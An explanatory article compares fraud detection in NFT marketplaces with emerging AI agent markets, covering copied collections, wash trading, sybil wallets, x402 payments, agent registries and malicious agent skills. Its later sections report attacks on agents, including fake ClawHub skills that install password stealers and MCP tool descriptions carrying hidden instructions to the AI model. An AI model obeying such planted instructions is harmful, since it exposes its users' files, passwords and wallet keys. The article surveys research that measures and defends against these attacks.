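# Crypto marketplace fraud detection as a guide to policing markets of AI agents

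## What do crypto marketplaces and AI agent markets have in common?

A crypto marketplace is a website where people buy and sell digital tokens, and a blockchain records who owns them. In the newer AI agent markets, the buyers or sellers are AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions themselves. These agents trade services with little or no human approval of each deal. Anyone can join either kind of market, and both record payments on a public ledger.

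Crypto marketplaces have spent years fighting sellers who copy other people's work, traders who trade with themselves and single users who pose as many. Because the ledgers are public, outsiders could measure how well the marketplaces stopped them. Researchers only began to measure agent markets in 2025 and 2026, so it is still unclear how much of the crypto record applies to them.

### Ledgers, wallets and gas

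A blockchain is a list of transactions that a network of computers maintains together. The computers agree on each new batch of entries by a fixed procedure, so no single company holds the master copy, and in practice nobody can delete an old entry. Anyone can read the entire list on large public chains such as Ethereum.

The parties on the list are wallets, also known as addresses or accounts. A wallet has a public string of characters, which works like an account number, and a matching secret key, and whoever has the key controls whatever the wallet holds. Anyone can make a wallet for free, without giving a name or getting permission, so a person may have one or ten thousand, and the ledger does not show which. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies meet, lists this freedom from registration among the characteristic features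 of cryptocurrencies. It also lists irreversibility, which means that no bank can reverse a payment once it has gone through.

Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for the computing work that each transaction from a wallet causes. The fee is the number of gas units used times the current price per unit, which rises when the network is busy. A transaction that uses 50,000 units at a price of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) costs 0.0005 ether. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Gas and fees*, the fee exists partly to protect the network from spam. It gives little protection against fraud, because identities are free and only transactions cost money. On cheaper chains such as Base, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, a transaction can cost a fraction of a cent.

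### Tokens, and the sites that sell them

Ethereum also runs smart contracts, which are programs on the chain that people trigger by sending a transaction. They are commonly used to issue tokens. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique token that usually points to a file such as an image. To mint an NFT is to create it, and the NFTs that one contract mints usually form a collection. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2023) explains that the contract's address and the token's number within the collection together identify an NFT. The image isn't part of this identifier, so someone else can create a second contract whose tokens point to the same image, and on the ledger those tokens are just as unique as the originals.

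A marketplace such as OpenSea, for years the biggest seller of NFTs, is a website plus a contract that swaps the token for the money, usually for a fee of between 1 and 2.5%. OpenSea controls what its own site displays, so it can delist (remove from the site) an item that it decides breaks its rules, but the token stays on the chain and in its owner's wallet. On its help page *Why are my items and collections delisted?*, OpenSea says of the token's presence on the chain, "we don't have the power to change that!" The owner can still send the token to somebody or offer it on another site that reads the same ledger and has not blocked it.

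Costs can also favour people who copy others' work. Some marketplaces have let anyone mint NFTs for free and charged fees only when the NFTs sold. *How the DMCA Applies to NFTs* (2022), from the law firm Skadden, notes that someone who mints infringing NFTs this way pays nothing until an unsuspecting buyer purchases one.

### The three frauds

A copied asset is a listing that reuses or imitates another's name, file or identity so that buyers mistake it for the original. Suppose an illustrator mints a hundred drawings as a collection named Harbour Cats. A stranger saves the images, mints them again from a new contract and lists them at half the price as Harbour Cats Official. The buyers get working NFTs that point to the right drawings, but the illustrator gets nothing. OpenSea can delist a collection if its name is too close to an existing one. Applying that rule takes judgement, because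 the ledger shows which contract came first, but the older contract may itself be the copy if the thief minted before the artist did.

Wash trading is trading with oneself or a partner to create the appearance of demand or to collect rewards. Tom owns one NFT and two wallets. He sells the NFT from the first wallet to the second for 10 ether, back to the first for 12, and to the second again for 15. The ledger now shows three sales at rising prices, and a newcomer may think 14 ether is a bargain. Tom still has the NFT, and at a marketplace fee of 2%, the 37 ether of apparent sales cost him only 0.74 ether plus gas.

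Tom may not need the newcomer to make a profit. La Morgia and colleagues describe marketplaces that pay users reward tokens according to their trading volume. If Tom's reward for 37 ether of volume is worth more than his costs, he profits, and the only victims are the marketplace and its honest users, who share the rewards with him.

A sybil is one of many identities that a single party runs in a system that treats each as a separate participant. Suppose a new service announces an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens, and promises 100 tokens to every wallet that has used it at least five times. A student makes 300 wallets, sends each a little ether for transaction fees, and has a script perform five small transactions from every one. The student collects 30,000 tokens, while an honest user collects 100. The wallet that sent the ether is a common funder, which investigators treat as evidence,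 but not proof, that one party controls the wallets it funded. An exchange also sends money to thousands of wallets whose owners have never met, so La Morgia and colleagues removed exchanges from their data before looking for common funders.

The frauds overlap in practice. Tom's two wallets are sybils, and a copyist can use wash trades to make a fake collection look popular. It still helps to distinguish the frauds by what they misrepresent. The copyist misleads buyers about what they are buying, Tom misleads them about how much other people want an item, and the student misleads the service about how many people are using it.

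### How an AI agent pays for something

Suppose an agent preparing a market summary for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, needs one set of prices from a site that charges a cent. Paying by card would be impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) lists the standard US online rate at the payment processor Stripe as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee would be about thirty times the price of the data. Settlement would commonly take one to three business days.

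x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web request, usually in stablecoins, with no account and no card. Coinbase developed it. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code in the web's basic protocol, HTTP, that had long lain dormant. The current version, x402 v2, dates from December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*.

The agent first asks the site for the data, as any browser would. The server replies with the 402 code and its payment terms instead of the data. In the example in *x402 Specification v2*, the terms are a payment of 10,000 of the smallest units of USDC, or one cent, to a given wallet on a given blockchain within 60 seconds. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar.

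The agent then signs an authorisation with its wallet's key. The authorisation contains the payer's wallet, the payee's wallet, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a random number. The USDC contract accepts each number only once, so nobody can use the same authorisation twice. In the example, it lasts 65 seconds. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached.

A service called a facilitator usually then checks the payment for the seller and puts it on the blockchain. It confirms that the signature is genuine, that the wallet holds enough USDC and that the payment matches the seller's terms, and it simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through. In the sequence set out in *x402*, Coinbase's code repository for the project, the server does the work only after this check. The facilitator then submits the authorisation to the chain and pays the gas. Once the chain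 has confirmed the transfer, the server sends the agent its data with a receipt. The facilitator never holds the money and cannot redirect it, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. According to Base's documentation, *x402 payments*, the whole exchange takes a few seconds and needs no human approval.

Very little of this reaches the ledger. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that the request and the 402 reply both happen off the chain. The ledger shows only a transfer of USDC from one wallet to another, which looks like any other transfer of the same technical type. An outsider cannot see what the payer bought, whether the seller delivered it, or who controls the wallets. Ling and colleagues distinguish the payer, who signs, from the facilitator, who pays the gas, and the operator, who may control many paying and receiving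 wallets at once. The ledger records the payer and the facilitator but not the operator, who matters most to anyone looking for fraud.

*Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026) reported in July that American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe had joined the foundation that oversees the x402 protocol under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer agent payments, counts over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026 and more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October. These figures count ledger entries, so they don't measure how many payments had a real customer behind them or how many identities belonged to a working agent.

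Clients need to know which agents to pay, as well as how to pay them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes an Ethereum standard to help them choose, with public registries that record agents' identities, client feedback about them and the results of independent checks on their work. The identity and feedback registries have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

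### Why the comparison is plausible

Creating an identity is free in both crypto marketplaces and AI agent markets because an agent's wallet is an ordinary crypto wallet. Registering an agent under ERC-8004 costs little more than a gas fee. Xiong and colleagues note that each registered agent identity is an NFT, built on the same technical standard as NFT artworks, and that its owner can transfer it like any other NFT.

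Listing is also open in both markets. Anyone can mint a token and offer it for sale, and Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anduin* that anyone can put a paid service online with whatever description they like. The Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, may screen sellers. Ramji and colleagues describe it as a curated list of vetted providers, whereas Ling and colleagues describe it as a place where sellers register to be found. Either way, its control over sellers has the same weakness as OpenSea's, because a seller dropped from the catalogue can keep taking payments at the same web address from any agent that already knows it.

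Payments are public in both markets, which makes outside measurement possible, but the match is looser here. When an NFT changes hands in an ordinary marketplace sale, both the token and the money move on the ledger, so a researcher can see the same item return to its first owner, as Tom's did. In an x402 purchase, only the money moves on the ledger, so the researcher has to work from the payments alone.

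Last, buyers and sellers in both markets are strangers. Someone who buys an NFT often knows the seller only as an address, and OpenSea advises buyers to research the creator and the smart contract. Ramji and colleagues argue that agents are worse placed than people, because agents cannot efficiently draw on the brands, reviews and legal recourse that people rely on. The median x402 payment in their data was one cent, too little to justify spending even a dollar to investigate the seller. The x402 cycle also has no step for a refund if the seller delivers something worthless.

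### The test

Their shared features make it reasonable to expect similar problems in both markets, but do not prove that those problems will occur. We can use crypto's record to predict a problem in agent markets if the same cause is present there and early agent data show the same result.

A comparison of the two kinds of market should cover both the cause of a fraud and the fraud itself. For example, traders on crypto marketplaces have wash traded to earn reward tokens. If an agent market also pays out according to volume, the crypto record is a reason to expect wash trading there, but it remains an expectation until somebody measures that market. If researchers instead find many fake payments in an agent market that pays no rewards, the fakes must have some other motive, and there is no good reason to think that what worked against reward farming would work there.

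The second half is harder to satisfy, partly because the agent data are so new. La Morgia and colleagues had Ethereum data from its first block in July 2015 to January 2022. Ling and colleagues had 280 days of x402 payments, and Xiong and colleagues had about three and a half months of ERC-8004. Over periods that short, a quirk of the launch period could easily be mistaken for a lasting pattern.

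Neither market has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which cases are fraud, so researchers infer fraud from patterns, many of which they identified by studying human traders. Ling and colleagues point out that several of these patterns are weaker evidence of fraud among agents. An honest agent is automated, and it may pay the same tiny sum thousands of times because that is the price. An NFT-era detector could therefore give the same result in an agent market because it mistakes ordinary agents for wash traders. Similar results from the two markets are evidence of similar fraud only to the extent that the detector works on agents.

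## How well did NFT marketplaces catch copied assets?

Copying looks like the easiest of the three frauds to catch by computer, because software can measure how closely a copy resembles the original. But marketplaces barely tried in the first years of the NFT boom. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (Das, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studied the eight largest marketplaces by trading volume and reported that none checked whether a new NFT's image already belonged to another NFT. By late 2022, OpenSea said it was doing this within seconds. It has published very little about the copies its system misses, so the best figures on copying come from researchers who built their own detectors, which also make mistakes, some of them large.

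### Three ways to copy, and a detector for each

Some copyists imitate a collection's name. OpenSea stopped people from reusing popular collection names or using certain special characters, but Das and colleagues found that adding a full stop at the end or changing the capitals was often enough to evade the block. One fake of CryptoSpells, for instance, was called Cryptospells. The restrictions also affected honest people, including French users who complained that they couldn't put accents in their titles.

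The usual way to detect copied names is to measure edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. Harbor Cats is at distance 1 from Harbour Cats, and Harbour Cats Official is at distance 9 because it adds a space and eight letters. Das and colleagues flagged pairs at distance 2 or less, so they would have missed the stranger who sold the illustrator's drawings as Harbour Cats Official.

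Other copyists reuse the file address, so their tokens point to the same file as the originals. String matching, which compares two addresses character by character, finds these cases. IPFS, a shared storage network that derives a file's address from its contents, complicates the comparison because many websites give access to the same file. Das and colleagues therefore removed the website's part of the address and compared the rest.

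A more careful copyist saves the picture and uploads it again, which gives it a new address. Comparing the files won't reveal the copy if the copyist has changed even one pixel, but comparing their perceptual hashes helps. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar hashes.

The difference hash is one of the simplest kinds. The software shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and writes 1 where a square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and 0 where it isn't. With brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white), one of the cat drawings might shrink to this:

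| Row | Brightness of the five squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 180, 150, 120, 60 | 1111 |
| 2 | 90, 140, 130, 80, 95 | 0110 |
| 3 | 30, 40, 35, 100, 110 | 0100 |

The hash is 1111 0110 0100, and the distance between two hashes is the number of positions where they differ. If the stranger brightens the whole drawing by 20, every comparison comes out the same, so the distance is 0. If the stranger adds a small pale mark that raises the 35 to 45, the third row becomes 0000, and the distance is 1. A detector that treats any distance below 3 as a copy catches both. But if the stranger mirrors the drawing, the hash becomes 0000 1001 1101, which differs in 10 of the 12 positions, and the detector misses a copy that any person would spot. The detector can catch mirrored copies if it also stores a hash of each original's mirror image.

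A full-size difference hash typically has 64 bits, from eight rows of nine squares. *Cybersquatting in Web3* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of NFT collections with imitative names, follows the convention that a distance below 10 means similar and below 5 means nearly identical. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more images that aren't copies, since two different cats in the same pose on the same plain background shrink to almost the same grid.

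### What the first count found

Das and colleagues ran all three kinds of search on 12,215,650 NFTs in 236,057 OpenSea collections.

Among collections with at least ten NFTs and a name longer than seven characters, they found 322 pairs with matching names in which one collection had OpenSea's verified badge. Two researchers separately compared the images in 100 of these pairs, and both judged the images similar enough to mislead a buyer in only 11. OpenSea had already taken down another 11 imitating collections between June and December 2021. Even if all of those were in the sample, 78 of the 100 pairs showed no clear sign of fraud.

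The search for reused addresses covered 8.4 million image addresses, of which about 2.4 million had at least one duplicate. Much of this repetition probably has an innocent explanation. Wang, Gao and Wei (2022), in *Do NFTs' Owners Really Possess their Assets?*, traced the files behind 12,353 Ethereum contracts and found that 78% of the duplicated files recurred only within a single collection. The most repeated image was a notice reading "MOVED TO MATIC", which appeared on 94,749 tokens because the maker of a blockchain game had moved its artwork to another network. Duplication across contracts can also be innocent. The largest group of contracts with files in common, with 10,000 shared addresses, consisted of four contracts all named SU Squares. Wang and colleagues thought such groups might be successive versions of one project, though they could not rule out counterfeits.

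Image matching worked best. Das and colleagues downloaded almost 10 million images, ignored matches within a collection and found 59,425 pairs with identical perceptual hashes. In a random sample of 100 pairs, 90 were visually identical, which suggests about 53,000 identical pairs overall. The number of copied pictures could be much smaller, because one picture that appears in 100 collections makes 4,950 pairs. The search also missed mirrored copies and many altered ones because it required identical hashes.

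Das and colleagues had no list of known copies to test their detectors against, so their samples show how often a flag was right but not how many copies the detectors missed.

### Eight thousand imitators

Ma and colleagues give some idea of what the name search missed. They generated variants of the names of 996 of the most valuable NFT projects, using software that security researchers use to predict deceptive web addresses. They then looked for those variants among 220,918 Ethereum collections, using data up to September 2023. After dropping official spin-offs and any collection older than its supposed target, and applying one last filter, they counted 8,019 collections that imitated 654 of the projects.

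Two-thirds of the imitators kept the full original name and added to it, often with "NFT" or "official". Edit distance is bad at catching such names. When Ma and colleagues ran Das and colleagues' edit-distance search on the data Ma's team had collected, it found only 424 of the 7,316 imitators whose names were not exact copies, or about 6%. Ma and colleagues also checked 111 collections that this search flagged and their own method did not. Of these, 94 were independent projects, such as CryptoCars, whose name differs from CryptoDads by two letters, and 17 were imitations that their method had missed.

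Since a similar name doesn't prove a fraud, the last filter was a manual review with five tests. Ma and colleagues kept a collection if it met at least four:

- Its floor price, the cheapest asking price in the collection, fell more than 90% from its peak and did not recover for 30 days.
- Its monthly transfers fell more than 90% from their peak and stayed low for two months.
- Its social media showed no activity in the 30 days after its last activity on the ledger.
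- A public source, such as the ledger-browsing site Etherscan, explicitly marked its contract as malicious.
- Its images were within a difference-hash distance of 5 of the target's.

A fan might openly launch a tribute called Harbour Cats Club, sell a few dozen NFTs and give up. If the price then collapses, trading stops and the project's account goes quiet, the project meets three of the five tests even though the fan deceived no one. Many honest projects ended this way because the whole market crashed during the study period. By one estimate from May 2022, the number of NFT sales was more than 90% below the previous year's. The tests for price, trading and silence detect failure well but do little to distinguish a failed fraud from a failed business.

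The rule does contain a safeguard, since no collection can score four without either a malicious label or matching images. A tribute with original drawings and no label therefore isn't counted. But a tribute with borrowed drawings is counted if it fails commercially, because the failure supplies the other three points. A counterfeit that holds its price and keeps trading also goes uncounted, because it can't score more than three even if it has stolen every image and Etherscan has labelled it a scam.

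The study may be largely a count of name imitators that somebody had already reported. Ma and colleagues found images with identical hashes in 357 of the imitating collections and similar images in 264, which makes at most 621 of the 8,019. For the other nine in ten, the fourth point should have come from a malicious label. However, the reviewers may have seen more matching images than the automated comparison did, since the team downloaded only about 10.8 million images from 80.7 million addresses. Shared images are also weak evidence against some imitators of mfers and Nouns, two of the five most imitated projects, because both had put their artwork in the public domain.

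The $59.26 million that Ma and colleagues attribute to these collections is their creators' income, with about $53 million from fees people paid to mint the NFTs and about $6 million from royalties on later sales. About 72% of the collections earned nothing, and the top tenth of earners took 85% of the total. The figure leaves out the rest of what buyers paid each other for worthless tokens, and it includes money from people who knew they were buying a derivative. I would read it as a rough estimate of what imitators earned, not of what buyers lost.

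The count of more than 670,000 victims is less reliable. Ma and colleagues define a victim as someone who paid a minting fee or bought on a marketplace, but several of the collections with the most victims spread by airdropping free tokens with links to phishing sites. The count may therefore include people who paid nothing.

### The cap that lasted less than a day

In January 2022, OpenSea inadvertently revealed that over 80% of the NFTs made with its free minting tool were plagiarized. The tool, introduced in December 2020, left the gas fee for the eventual buyer to pay. The Block's *OpenSea reveals that over 80% of its free NFT mints were plagiarized* (2022) reported that on 27 January the company limited each user to five collections of up to 50 items. Creators complained that they could no longer finish their collections, and OpenSea withdrew the cap and apologized the same day.

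OpenSea said it had wanted a cap because over 80% of the items made with its free tool were "plagiarized works, fake collections, and spam", as quoted in VICE's *More Than 80% of NFTs Created for Free on OpenSea Are Fraud*. OpenSea had little reason to exaggerate such an embarrassing number. But it did not say how it had sorted the items or how much of the 80% was spam, which may not copy anyone's work, and the figure applies only to the free tool.

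It is still far more than one would guess from the few hundred name pairs that Das and colleagues found on the same site. Part of the gap must come from the limits of their comparisons. Their name search looked only for copies of verified collections, and their image search compared NFTs only with other NFTs. If a thief took a picture from an artist who had never minted anything and minted it once, their data contained nothing to match it with.

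I doubt the cap of 250 items per user would have stopped many copyists, because new wallets are free and somebody with 20 of them could still have minted 5,000 items. An honest artist who wanted to release 1,000 pieces under one name couldn't get around the cap that way, and these were the artists who complained.

### OpenSea's copy detection

In May 2022, OpenSea announced a system that would scan every NFT on the site for copies of a set of authentic collections, including mirrored and rotated versions, starting with some of the most copied collections. People would review its recommendations for removal. In June, OpenSea's chief executive wrote in *Our Efforts to Curb Fraud and Plagiarism* that the system had removed a "significant number" of copies, but he gave no count.

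The later results are mostly about speed. A few months after the launch, OpenSea's *An Update on Verification and Copymint Prevention* reported that copies of badged collections were detected and removed in two hours or less. On 31 October 2022, in a statement that FullyCrypto reproduced, the company said a new version could identify exact, mirrored and approximate copies "within seconds of a mint".

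Scale AI, which supplied detection models to OpenSea, says its neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and its software finds the closest matches for every new item. An hourly job picks up items that the live check missed, and occasional scans of the whole catalogue apply improved models to old listings. Scale AI reports processing up to 50 million items a week at 95% average precision. It doesn't say whether this means that about 95 of every 100 flags were right, or whether it is the machine-learning score of the same name, which combines correct flags with missed copies on a test set. It also doesn't say what it tested on, and it gives no separate figure for copies missed.

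Ma and colleagues found that more than 80% of the imitating collections they studied traded for no longer than a day, so a response that took a week would have come too late for most of them. It's hard to know how much OpenSea contributed to these short trading periods, since a collection may stop trading because the site removed it or because nobody wants it.

Delisting also does little to reduce copyists' main source of income, the minting fees that buyers pay to the copyist's contract before anyone resells the token on a marketplace. These fees made up roughly 90% of the money in Ma and colleagues' total. The number of new imitating collections peaked in June 2022, the month after OpenSea announced its system. This suggests that copyists weren't quickly deterred, but it doesn't prove that the system failed, because NFT activity in general was also high at the time.

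The system's coverage was also limited because OpenSea compared new items only with collections that had its badge. It initially invited creators to apply for verification only if their collections had traded at least 100 ether, later cut to 75. The illustrator with a hundred cat drawings would almost certainly have fallen below both thresholds, so a thief could have copied the drawings without triggering a match. Well-known work was not entirely safe either. Blockworks' *Scammers Spread Fake Reddit NFTs on OpenSea* describes counterfeits of Reddit's avatars that appeared on the official collection's own page and came down after the outlet asked about them.

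### Who copied whom?

When a detector finds identical drawings in two collections, the match can't show which is the original, because the distance between the two images is the same in either direction. Identifying the original takes other evidence, most obviously the date.

La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli (2023), in *Visually Wired NFTs*, used dates to map "visual inspiration" among NFTs. They had no minting times, so they used the date of first sale and assumed that the later of two similar images was inspired by the earlier. This works tolerably for tracing influence in general, which was their aim, with plagiarism as an extreme case. It would be poor evidence against a particular seller, because an original that first sold after its copy would be mistaken for the copy. Minting dates are better, but they still mislead if the thief minted first. Ma and colleagues dropped every collection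 older than its target, so their method would have missed such a thief.

Sometimes the ledger's record of origin is itself part of the fraud. *SoK*, a survey of NFT security by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2023), describes sleepminting, in which an attacker writes a contract with a hidden backdoor, mints a token into a famous artist's wallet and then uses the backdoor to take it out without the artist's approval. The ledger then shows the artist as the token's first owner. In one case, the attacker minted a supposed second edition of *Everydays: The First 5,000 Days*, a work by the digital artist Beeple that had sold for $69.3 million, and put it up for sale. OpenSea and its rival Rarible both deactivated the listing. The survey also describes how the painter Aja Trier's series of dogs in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* became NFTs without her permission. The originals were paintings,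 so no search of the blockchain could have found them.

Parodies and derivatives are difficult for a different reason, because everyone may agree on which work came first but dispute whether the later one is a fraud. CryptoPhunks is one letter away from CryptoPunks, the early collection whose style it borrows, and Das and colleagues mention it as an example of counterfeits, "also called copycats or parody projects". A buyer who mistakes a Phunk for a Punk has fallen for a copied asset in the sense used here, but one who wants a Phunk because it mocks the Punks has not, even though the name and pictures are the same.

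OpenSea promised to remove copies but leave room for "substantively additive remixes". Software can measure how much of an image has changed, but whether the change adds anything is a matter of taste and context, so the company kept human reviewers and later published a more detailed policy after consulting creators and collectors. The reviewers' judgements also trained the models, so a figure such as 95% precision depends partly on where they drew the line between a copy and a remix. A stricter or more lenient team could have got a different figure from the same listings.

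## Are AI agents and their tools being copied and impersonated?

Impersonation is well documented among the add-on tools that agents install. In early 2026, attackers filled a popular registry with hundreds of fake add-ons that stole passwords from the people who installed them. Many were named after familiar products. There is less evidence that agents themselves are being copied or impersonated. Researchers have found a large amount of repeated text in agent listings, but repetition can have several innocent causes.

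### What there is to copy

An agent's ERC-8004 token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services. Anyone can copy any of it. Suppose a firm registers an agent called Grain Watch that sells wheat prices for a cent. A stranger can register a second Grain Watch with the same description but a different service address, and customers who choose the second one will pay the stranger.

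Agents also depend on tools that other people write. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as a database search, and public registries list these servers by name. A skill is simpler. It is usually a text file of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with code. ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that went viral in early 2026.

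A fake tool can do more damage than a fake NFT. The buyer of a fake NFT loses the purchase price, but installing a fake skill may give a thief access to everything the agent can reach, including files, passwords and the keys to crypto wallets.

### Fifty descriptions for 76,000 agents

Xiong and colleagues crawled the ERC-8004 registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), another chain compatible with Ethereum. Of 173,473 registered agents, 98,702 had a usable description. These agents had only 14,530 distinct descriptions among them, and 77.3% of them, or about 76,000 agents, used one of the 50 most common. The other 22,000 or so agents had more than 14,000 descriptions among them, so there was little repetition outside the top 50.

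On BSC, two templates account for 85.2% of the usable descriptions, and most agents there advertise trading. The templates may only be default text that a service fills in when its users don't write their own, though a check built for NFT collections would treat them as mass copying. Ownership on BSC is also spread widely, with the top 1% of wallets holding 12.1% of the agents, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum. Thousands of customers of a trading service, each registering an agent with the default text, would produce this pattern, but so would one person with thousands of wallets. The descriptions don't show which happened.

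Some platforms also register agents on behalf of others. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, holds 605 identities in one contract, each linked to a different service. Xiong and colleagues tied 9,726 identities to seven such platforms, but these are only 5.6% of all registrations, so most of the repetition has no confirmed explanation.

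A copied description is also harmless to customers if the agent offers no service. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues counted repeated text but did not look for agents impersonating specific others, so their crawl does not show how many impostors there are.

### Look-alike tool servers

Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. On npm, a general registry for JavaScript software, they looked for packages that shared a core name but had different additions, such as package-mcp and package-mcp-server. They found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers. An attacker could imitate a trusted package by adding a plausible suffix to its name. But honest developers who write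 similar tools may also choose nearly the same name, so the 408 groups show where users could be confused but don't measure how often anyone has tried to confuse them.

Li and Gao also found listings that an attacker could take over without changing the name. Many registries store only a link to the code, which is usually hosted on GitHub. If a developer deletes their GitHub account, the account name becomes available again after 90 days. An attacker can then claim it and upload a malicious program under the old title, and the registry will send users to that program. Account names were free to claim for 212 listings whose developers had deleted their accounts and another 304 whose developers had renamed them. Li and Gao reported their findings to mcp.so, the registry with the most reclaimable deleted accounts, and got no reply.

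Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied how listings change over time. In August 2026, the official MCP registry had 8,900 servers with more than one published version, and 370 of these had moved their service to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but the registry records nothing that would distinguish a migration from a takeover, and people who have already installed the server aren't notified. An NFT-style detector would miss a takeover because it compares different listings, and the impostor is a later version of the same listing.

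Actual attacks were much rarer in these data. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the AI model and found none, though the search would have missed well-disguised ones. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations of the attack.

### The fake skills on ClawHub

On ClawHub, by contrast, attackers began publishing harmful skills within weeks of the registry becoming popular. Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account that was a week old, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 harmful skills, found between 27 January and 1 February, that posed as legitimate tools. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a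 malware delivery system* describes one account that published over 300, with names such as "Yahoo Finance" and "Google Workspace".

Researchers call the campaign ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the attackers chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so the fakes appeared above the originals. Some skills then displayed a fake error message with a command that installed a password stealer when the user pasted it.

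Estimates of how common such skills are depend heavily on where and when researchers looked. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) both covered much larger collections than the security firm Koi did in the first ClawHub audit.

| Search | Skills examined | Found malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Later ClawHub scan | over 10,700 | over 824 | about 8% |
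| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |

The first two rows describe one registry during an attack. The last two are better guides to skills in general, but they are minimums because they include only skills that a detector flagged and researchers then confirmed. In *MalSkills*, that confirmation removed 220 of 620 flags.

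All four rows count listings, and one attacker can publish hundreds. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports at least 1,184 ClawHavoc skills from twelve accounts, 677 of them from one account. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity it measured to one actor, who used a template to imitate brands. A registry that spotted this template early could have stopped about half of that activity.

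### What ClawHub removed

ClawHub responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. OpenClaw said in its announcement that the site approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones and rescans everything daily. It also warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service, and used the same kind of lure as the original campaign. In another, the attacker had added 22 megabytes of padding to the file because many scanners skip files that large. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported 157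 skills, and registries removed all of them, so operators seem willing to act once outsiders find malicious skills.

As with delisted NFTs, removal from the site was incomplete. ClawHub's skills were also stored in a public GitHub repository, and OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that skills deleted from the registry remained there, where people were still copying them.

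The text of a skill is public, so outsiders could also test how much the scanners missed, which OpenSea's published figures never allowed. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study separate from the ERC-8004 crawl, compared three scanners: VirusTotal, a program that searches for suspicious patterns, and an AI model. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, but all three flagged only 446. Two security specialists then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they thought needed review, the AI model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern search 22%. These are not malware detection rates, because a skill could need review without being malware, but they suggest that a clean result from any one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

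### Which NFT detectors still work?

Name matching can be applied to agent tools almost unchanged, but it has the same weaknesses as it does for NFTs. The edit-distance limit of two that Das and colleagues used for NFTs would miss the pair github-mcp and github-mcp-server, because the names are seven characters apart. A search for added words would find it. False alarms are likely to be more common than among NFTs, because a tool that connects an agent to GitHub more or less needs "GitHub" in its name, whoever wrote it.

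For AI agents, the equivalent of comparing file addresses is comparing service addresses, but this mostly catches copies that don't divert payments. If the stranger copies Grain Watch's service address along with its name, customers who use that address reach the real Grain Watch and pay its wallet. To steal the payments, the stranger has to change the address, and then the addresses no longer match.

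Skills can be checked for copying with a rough equivalent of image matching. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels, instructions and code of skills separately and combines the results into one similarity score. Of 137,470 skills, 14.6% were redundant exact copies, and 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill.

The second figure is less reliable than the first. Zhu and colleagues tested their detector on 300 pairs, half of them real clones, and about 95% of its matches were right. But in the full collection it scored about 5 billion pairs, nearly all of them presumably unrelated. If it wrongly matched one pair in 5,000, it would produce a million false matches, about as many as the 1.06 million it reported. A test with 150 unrelated pairs is far too small to rule out an error rate that low.

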